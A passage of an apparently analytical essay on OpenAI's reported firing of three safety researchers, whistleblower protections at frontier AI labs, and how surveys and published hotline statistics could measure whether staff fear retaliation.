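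Outsiders can't settle who is right. Wiblin thinks the differing explanations make the official reasons look like pretexts. Wang says that she and her colleagues were not the first, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputes. But OpenAI did have a real leak to investigate, and a company with good evidence of misconduct might have legal reasons not to publish it. Zvi accepts that point, though he doubts OpenAI's account. Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

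The law may not protect the researchers even if their account is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, why that justified dismissing them, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

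Perceived reprisal risk depends less on whether OpenAI was justified than on what the remaining staff believe. A fair dismissal that the company doesn't explain can frighten people as much as an unfair one, because either way they don't learn what to avoid. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid both of talking to third parties and of raising safety concerns. He gave no numbers, he has an obvious interest in the claim, and any colleagues who contacted him after his dismissal were probably his friends. Zvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals at all, a striking change from September. But staff may also keep quiet about a dispute because they don't know the facts, because lawyers told them to, or because they side with the company.

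### Measuring the effect of a dismissal

To test Korbak's claim, a surveyor would need answers collected before 1 October. Asking staff in November whether they are more afraid than they were in the summer is a poor substitute, because the dismissals will have affected how they remember the summer. If AIWI's survey with Coventry University was open both before and after 1 October, AIWI could compare the earlier and later answers, provided it recorded which were which. But AIWI's promise not to compare companies would stop it from reporting OpenAI's staff separately.

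The surveyor would also have to ask the same questions and recruit in the same way each time, since a change in who is willing to answer can hide or reverse a trend. Following the same people would be better still, and respondents could link their answers without giving a name by inventing a code and entering it in each round. People who resign between rounds need a separate follow-up, because if the most frightened leave, average fear among those who remain will fall.

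A comparison group is necessary because many other things happened that autumn. Suppose, using invented figures, that random samples show the share of OpenAI staff who feared retaliation rising from 30% in early September to 45% in November, while the share at other labs rose from 28% to 34%. The best estimate of the dismissals' effect is the difference between the 15-point and 6-point increases, or 9 points. With 160 answers per group in each round, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so the true effect could be zero. Reducing the margin to 9 points would take about 420 answers per group in each round, far more than any known survey of lab staff about retaliation is likely to have collected.

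Even then, 9 points could be too low. Employees at Anthropic and Google also read about the dismissals, which may have caused some of their 6-point rise. September is also an odd starting point, because staff were unusually outspoken after Coxon's resignation. If they were less afraid than usual, some of the later rise in fear would have happened without the dismissals. Several earlier survey rounds would show the usual level of fear.

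The questions should also cover outside safety groups separately, because Wang worried in particular that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Employees could become much less open with auditors even if they still argue freely with their managers. Clear rules might limit that effect. The Journal reports that when Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" that month, it told employees they should share information with them except for a few categories such as model architectures.

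### What staff don't know and what companies publish

More than half of AIWI's 2025 respondents didn't know about their company's whistleblowing policy or where to find it. This is less surprising at companies that kept their policies private, but OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024.

OpenAI says that since April 2024 its staff have been able to report concerns anonymously through a 24-hour Integrity Line instead of going to a manager, human resources, compliance or legal. The company's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. It doesn't allow them to reveal trade secrets outside these protected disclosures.

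An employee who knows all this might still hesitate, because compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff handle reports of possible violations. According to Transformer, the legal team has a conflict of interest because the same lawyers would have to defend the company. The security team's role may look worse since October, when employees learned that security investigators had asked colleagues to unlock their phones.

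When Transformer wrote about Anthropic's own policy in December 2025, the company was about to publish it, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that the policy was not yet public. Four companies answered the Institute's second questionnaire of 2025: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, again declined.

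According to the Future of Life Institute's results, all four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said their policies cover credible safety concerns that break no specific rule. On paper, then, those three protect an engineer who reports doubts about a legal but dangerous release. None of the four ticked the box for concrete remedies for employees who suffer retaliation, such as reinstatement or compensation. OpenAI and xAI said they had no set timelines for acknowledging or resolving a report.

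A company's multiple-choice answers can also overstate its protections. The Institute asked whether policies explicitly protect people who go to outside parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most protective answer, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations. METR and Redwood Research are not such agencies, so an employee who relied on "Full" could badly misjudge what she was allowed to do.

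xAI's answers changed so much between the two questionnaires that they cast doubt on the method.

| Question | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the people who handle reports investigate without management's approval? | No | Yes |
| Which concerns does the policy explicitly cover? | Breaches of law, credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise on safety, misleading statements about AI | Breaches of law |
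| Can staff report anonymously? | No | Yes, but with no technical measures specified |
| Which of the listed forms of retaliation does it explicitly forbid? | Dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, blacklisting, legal action | None |

Either xAI rewrote its policy within four months, making it better in some ways and worse in others, or two people read the same policy very differently. If the company's own representatives can't describe the policy consistently, its engineers may not be able to either.

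When a company publishes its policy, surveyors can test whether employees know what it says. For example, they could ask OpenAI staff, "May you report a possible breach of securities law to the government without your employer's permission?" and count how many answer correctly. This is better than asking employees whether they know the policy, which encourages them to say yes, and some who do will be mistaken. A test question would separate people who have heard of the policy from people who could use it.

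### The figures that companies don't publish

To learn how a company's policy on raising concerns works in practice, outsiders would need to know how many reports the company receives, how they end, and how many employees claim retaliation. No frontier lab appears to publish any of these figures. The Institute didn't ask for them in either questionnaire, and OpenAI's page about its policy doesn't give the number of calls to the Integrity Line. Karl Koch of AIWI calls such statistics "Level 2 transparency", where the first level is the policy itself. In December 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing them and that it was unclear whether Anthropic would.

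Counts of employee reports would give surveyors a true figure to check their samples against, which they now lack. Suppose 10% of the volunteers in a survey of a 5,000-person lab say they used the hotline in the past year. That would be 500 people if the volunteers were typical. If the company had received hotline reports from only 50 people, hotline users must have been about 11 times as likely as their colleagues to take part. The surveyor would then have good reason to think the sample also over-represents people with a grievance.

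The counts would be hard to interpret alone, because a lab that received no reports might have no problems, or its staff might not trust the hotline. The share of reports made anonymously would help, since it covers everyone who used the channel, not just survey respondents. If that share rose sharply at OpenAI after October 2026, or the total number of reports fell sharply, that would support Korbak's claim better than anything he or the company has said so far.

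A company could also publish how many employees it dismissed within a year of their raising a concern under their own names, next to its dismissal rate for all staff. If a lab dismisses 4% of its employees a year and 50 people raise concerns this way, it would dismiss about two of them even if speaking up had no effect. If it dismissed ten, it would need to explain why. Dismissing only two would not prove that every dismissal was fair, but it would be evidence for a statement like OpenAI's that it does not dismiss people for speaking up.
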